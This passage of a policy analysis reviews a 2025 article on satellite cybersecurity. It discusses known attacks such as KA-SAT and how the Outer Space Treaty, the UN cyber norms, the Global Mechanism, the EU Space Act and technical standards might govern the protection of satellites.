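Other evidence shows that such attacks are possible. In 2023, a team from the French company Thales took control of an ESA test satellite, with the agency's permission. In late 2026, the space security conference CYSAT reported a flaw in a satellite radio that put 28 missions at risk. Researchers using AI also found a flaw in the software protecting NASA's links to its spacecraft. The flaw had gone unnoticed for three years and might have let an attacker take control of the spacecraft.

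An operator with a limited budget should therefore start with the ground network and the modems, where the known attacks happen and repairs are cheapest. The argument for building protection into new satellites is based more on the difficulty of adding it later than on any record of attacks. This argument is weaker for Starlink satellites, which SpaceX replaces after about five years.

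## The 2025 article on satellites: the international rules it asks for

A badly protected satellite network can harm people in countries whose governments have no authority over its operator. AlBlooshi, Alkhzaimi and Ahmad address this problem in the later part of their article, starting with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basic agreement on what countries may do in space. The treaty does not mention cybersecurity. UN bodies and others have since worked on rules for it, but no international framework "fully covers the cyber integrity of space systems". Each country therefore regulates in its own way, and the differences leave satellites that many countries share vulnerable.

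### What the 1967 treaty covers

AlBlooshi and colleagues are right about the treaty's wording. Its negotiators worried about nuclear weapons in orbit and territorial claims on the Moon, and computer networks barely existed. But a treaty can apply to things it doesn't mention. Article III, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, requires states to follow international law in space, including the UN Charter. The UK Space Agency's *Cyber resilience in space* (2025) takes this to mean that the Charter's ban on the use of force applies there too. On that view, a government that hacked a satellite and steered it into another would break the same law as if it had fired a missile.

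Many lawyers agree that existing law reaches cyberattacks on satellites. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study in which international law experts applied existing law to cyber operations, has a chapter on space. It is harder to judge whether less serious attacks count as a use of force. The UK Space Agency lists context, effects, gravity and intention as elements of the use of force, but admits that the term's meaning is unclear. Destroying a satellite would surely qualify and interrupting a television channel for an hour probably wouldn't, while disabling tens of thousands of modems falls somewhere between the two.

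Article VI supports the 2025 paper's case more strongly than the paper acknowledges. Governments are not normally responsible under international law for what private companies do on their own account, but they are responsible for what those companies do in space. Private operators also need "authorization and continuing supervision" from a government, according to the text in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. The treaty therefore already gives governments a reason to check how operators protect their satellites, and they can do this through licensing. A regulator could refuse a licence to a company that can't show how it will prevent unauthorized people from sending commands to its satellites. However, the treaty doesn't specify how good the protection has to be.

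It is also unclear who is responsible for a hacker's actions. Article VI covers national activities "in outer space", which may not include a criminal taking over a satellite from an apartment. Under a separate 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody in that country was at fault. If a hijacked satellite fell on a town, the launching country could be a victim of the hacking and still have to pay. The convention covers injuries and damaged property, but probably not lost internet connections, which are a much more likely result of an attack.

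### New rules or existing law

Other treaties fill part of the gap. The rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, forbid harmful interference with other countries' signals. In 2024 its radio board called on Russia to stop interfering with European satellites. The Budapest Convention of 2001 obliges its members to make hacking a crime, wherever the computer is, but Russia and China have not joined. The article's claim that no framework "fully" covers space systems is therefore true, but it would be too strong without the word "fully".

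Governments have argued for years about whether cyberspace needs new law. Russia and several allies want a binding treaty. The United States and European countries say that existing law is enough and that states should explain how they think it applies. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published their own positions, fewer than a fifth of the UN's members, though the African Union and the EU have also adopted joint ones. A government that suffers an attack will find it harder to show that the attacker broke a rule if few other states have said what they think the rule means.

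That debate is mostly about what attackers may do. The larger gap for satellites is in operators' obligations, where AlBlooshi and colleagues have a good case for new rules. No worldwide rule required the company running KA-SAT's ground network to configure its remote access properly. An American company owned the satellite, a contractor in Italy ran the ground network, and the damage spread from Ukraine to Germany.

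KA-SAT is weaker evidence that differences between national rules cause the damage. Italy and Germany were both subject to EU telecoms law, which already gave network providers a general duty to manage their security risks, but the attackers got in anyway. Uneven rules could still become a problem if satellite companies start choosing lenient countries to license them, as many shipowners do.

### Who could make operators act

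AlBlooshi and colleagues leave enforcement to national governments rather than asking for a world regulator. Governments can license operators, fine them or refuse to buy from them.

The United States has tried using government purchasing to make satellites more secure. In Via Satellite's *Securing the Final Frontier* (2025), Lauryn Williams, who led the Biden White House's work on space cybersecurity, says officials consulted more than 125 companies before agreeing on minimum requirements for space systems. President Biden included the requirements in his final cybersecurity order in January 2025, and the Trump administration kept them. The order told NASA and other civilian agencies to propose contract terms, such as requiring satellites to reject unauthorized commands. A company that won't accept such terms loses the contract, and one that lies about meeting them risks a fraud case.

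A government's threat to drop a satellite provider only works if it has another one to use. Ukraine could hardly threaten to drop Starlink in the middle of a war. Small countries, which Alkhzaimi was most concerned about at Davos, buy too little to dictate terms, so procurement helps them least.

Shared international benchmarks could help those countries more. In Computer Weekly's *As space gets crowded, cyber threats from jamming to stalker satellites loom*, Patrick Trinkler, head of the space security company CYSEC, argues that an operator should not use the same encryption key for its whole fleet, because anyone who stole the key could reach every satellite. A standards body could include that rule in a benchmark, and a government with no space engineers of its own could copy it into its licences. Companies are free to ignore the rule until a government or customer requires it.

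The article's model for sharing threat information is the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Space ISAC), an industry body based in the United States. An operator that notices someone trying stolen passwords on its ground stations can pass on the internet addresses behind the attempts, so that other members can block them before the attacker reaches their networks. But sharing is voluntary, and a company that has just suffered a break-in may prefer to keep quiet. Williams says governments often know more about the attackers but can't tell companies because the information is classified. Williams wants them to declassify more of it. The Trump administration has paused a government working group on space, so Space ISAC may have to do more of the organising.

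Some laws require companies to report attacks. NIS2, the EU's directive on essential services, requires many ground station operators to warn the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours. This doesn't guarantee that other operators will hear about the attack in time to protect themselves.

### UN norms when the attacker is a state

AlBlooshi and colleagues also want to adapt UN cyber norms to space. In 2015 a Group of Governmental Experts from 20 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Two of them are that states should not damage critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations and should not knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory. Others cover supply chain safety and the reporting of software flaws. In 2021 an Open-Ended Working Group, which any UN member could join, also endorsed the norms.

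The article does not specify which norms to adapt or how. The simplest step would be for governments to declare that they regard satellites and their control stations as critical infrastructure, which would bring them under existing norms.

No court enforces the norms, and some of the governments that accepted them are likely attackers. Russia joined the consensus in both 2015 and 2021, and a cyberattack disrupted the KA-SAT satellite network in February 2022. The EU, Britain, the United States and several other countries publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, almost eleven weeks later. Russia denies carrying out such attacks. The EU said that day that it was considering further steps, but it announced no penalty.

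Russia could also defend itself by citing the norm on critical infrastructure, which rules out only attacks that break international law. In wartime, that law permits some attacks on civilian equipment that the enemy's armed forces use. A Russian diplomat told a UN committee in October 2022 that commercial satellites serving military purposes could be legitimate targets, and AlBlooshi and colleagues warn that Starlink and similar networks may become military targets. If Russia ever admitted to the KA-SAT attack, it could argue that it had struck Ukrainian military communications, although that would not easily excuse the damage to customers in the rest of Europe.

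Defenders of the norms reply that the norms give governments a shared basis for accusations. In its statement on KA-SAT, the EU accused Russia of acting against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. The EU did not first have to prove that the attack was an illegal use of force, and governments that disagree about what counts as one could make the same accusation. The norms also help states that intend to follow them. A government can protect its own ground stations and help a neighbour after an attack, whatever Russia does.

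This is a good argument for keeping the norms, but they don't seem to have deterred Russia. Williams cites a May 2025 case in which Kremlin-aligned hackers took over a television satellite serving Ukraine and broadcast Moscow's Victory Day parade. The EU has also been preparing to respond by other means. In September 2026 its member states strengthened their joint arrangements for dealing with hostile behaviour in space, according to the Council of the EU's *Council strengthens EU space threat response architecture* (2026).

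AlBlooshi and colleagues consider agreement most important for the command and control of satellites, because interference could cause a collision, and the debris could threaten other satellites for years. Command and control may also be the most promising place to start, since the debris would put the attacker's own satellites at risk. A UN resolution against testing missiles that destroy satellites is a partial precedent. In December 2022, 155 states voted for it, but Russia and China voted against it, even though debris endangers their satellites as much as anyone's.

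### The UN talks in 2026

The Open-Ended Working Group had finished its work when the article appeared in October 2025. Its successor is the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* describes it as the UN's first permanent structure for cybersecurity and international security. The Mechanism opened in March 2026 and will hold a plenary every year and a review every five years. Its work includes norms, international law and help for countries with little expertise.

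Satellites have come up only briefly in the UN's Global Mechanism. At its first full session in July 2026, delegations raised the risk of disruption to orbital infrastructure, undersea cables and data centres, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Australia and Egypt are leading a group on threats to critical infrastructure. That group would be the natural place to take up the article's proposal. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first meetings of this group and a second group, on capacity-building, for 7–11 December 2026.

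The Mechanism works by consensus, so any government can block a decision. Governments can also object to outside organisations taking part, and UNIDIR reports that some have. These objections are a particular problem for satellites, because companies run most of them and know most about how they fail. The UN also discusses weapons in space in a separate working group, so each group could easily leave cyberattacks on satellites to the other.

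### The EU Space Act

In June 2025, the European Commission proposed a more forceful approach, the Space Act, which would set common rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact. The rules would apply to satellite operators and launch companies in all 27 member states, and to foreign companies that want to serve EU customers. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Space Act would clearly cover a satellite that an operator builds for its own network. It comes closest to the shared binding standards that AlBlooshi and colleagues want, although it would apply in only one region.

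The Commission first planned a separate set of cybersecurity rules for space. As the law firm E+H explains in *EU Space Act vs NIS2*, the draft that member states discussed in March 2026 instead fits space into the EU's existing cybersecurity laws. The European Parliament's industry committee also wants to build on NIS2. This should spare companies overlapping duties, but rules written for hospitals and power companies will need substantial changes to suit satellites, which technicians can't reach.

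The committee backed the Act in November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). The committee also wants a European network for sharing information on threats. Under the Act, a foreign operator could enter the EU market more easily if the Commission judged its home country's rules equivalent. The committee wants to limit these decisions to four years, with a possible one-year extension, and to restrict them to countries that open their own markets to European operators.

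The American government has objected to the Act, arguing that it would put unacceptable burdens on American companies. Those companies have the most to lose, since SpaceX alone runs most of the world's active satellites. The EU's legal advisers have also raised questions, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback* (2026). One difficulty is that the EU's treaties do not let it harmonise national laws under its space powers, so the Commission has based the Act on its powers over the single market.

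The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) reports that member states welcomed the simpler draft but still disagreed in May 2026 over the Act's scope, its supervision and how to treat satellites with both civilian and military uses. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's space commissioner, told ministers that such satellites can collide or be attacked like any others and should meet the same technical requirements, according to Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on space act*. KA-SAT supports his point, because the same network served households and, by some accounts, soldiers. But governments are understandably reluctant to give EU officials a say over systems their armed forces use.

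Under the member states' draft of the Act, international organisations such as the European Space Agency would have no direct obligations unless they signed an agreement with the EU, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Kubilius hoped for a deal on the Act in the second half of 2026, but the committee only approved opening negotiations with member states in November, so one is unlikely before the end of the year.

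### Technical standards

Laws like the Space Act need standards that define adequate protection. Computer Weekly reports that space companies complain about a lack of security standards, and Trinkler wants the industry to develop shared ones before regulators impose their own. Trinkler's model is the Linux Foundation, which brings companies together to work on open-source software. The engineers who build satellites probably know best what is practical, but they work for the companies that would have to pay for a strict standard. CYSEC also sells key-management software that such a standard might require.

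Some standards and guidance for securing space systems already exist. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, through which space agencies agree on technical formats, has published a standard for encrypting and authenticating the signals between a spacecraft and the ground. NIST has issued guidance on securing ground stations, and in 2023 a group at the engineering association IEEE began drafting a standard for whole space systems. Regulators still lack an agreed minimum that an outside assessor can check. Even a sound standard also depends on the code that implements it, and the NASA software in which researchers found a flaw implements the space agencies' encryption standard.

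Britain has begun with ground stations. The UK Space Agency has written a voluntary specification for them with several levels of protection, so that a university running one small satellite need not spend as much as a military supplier. The agency is also reviewing its regulations, aiming to set proportionate requirements for protecting space systems and to give national security more weight in licensing.
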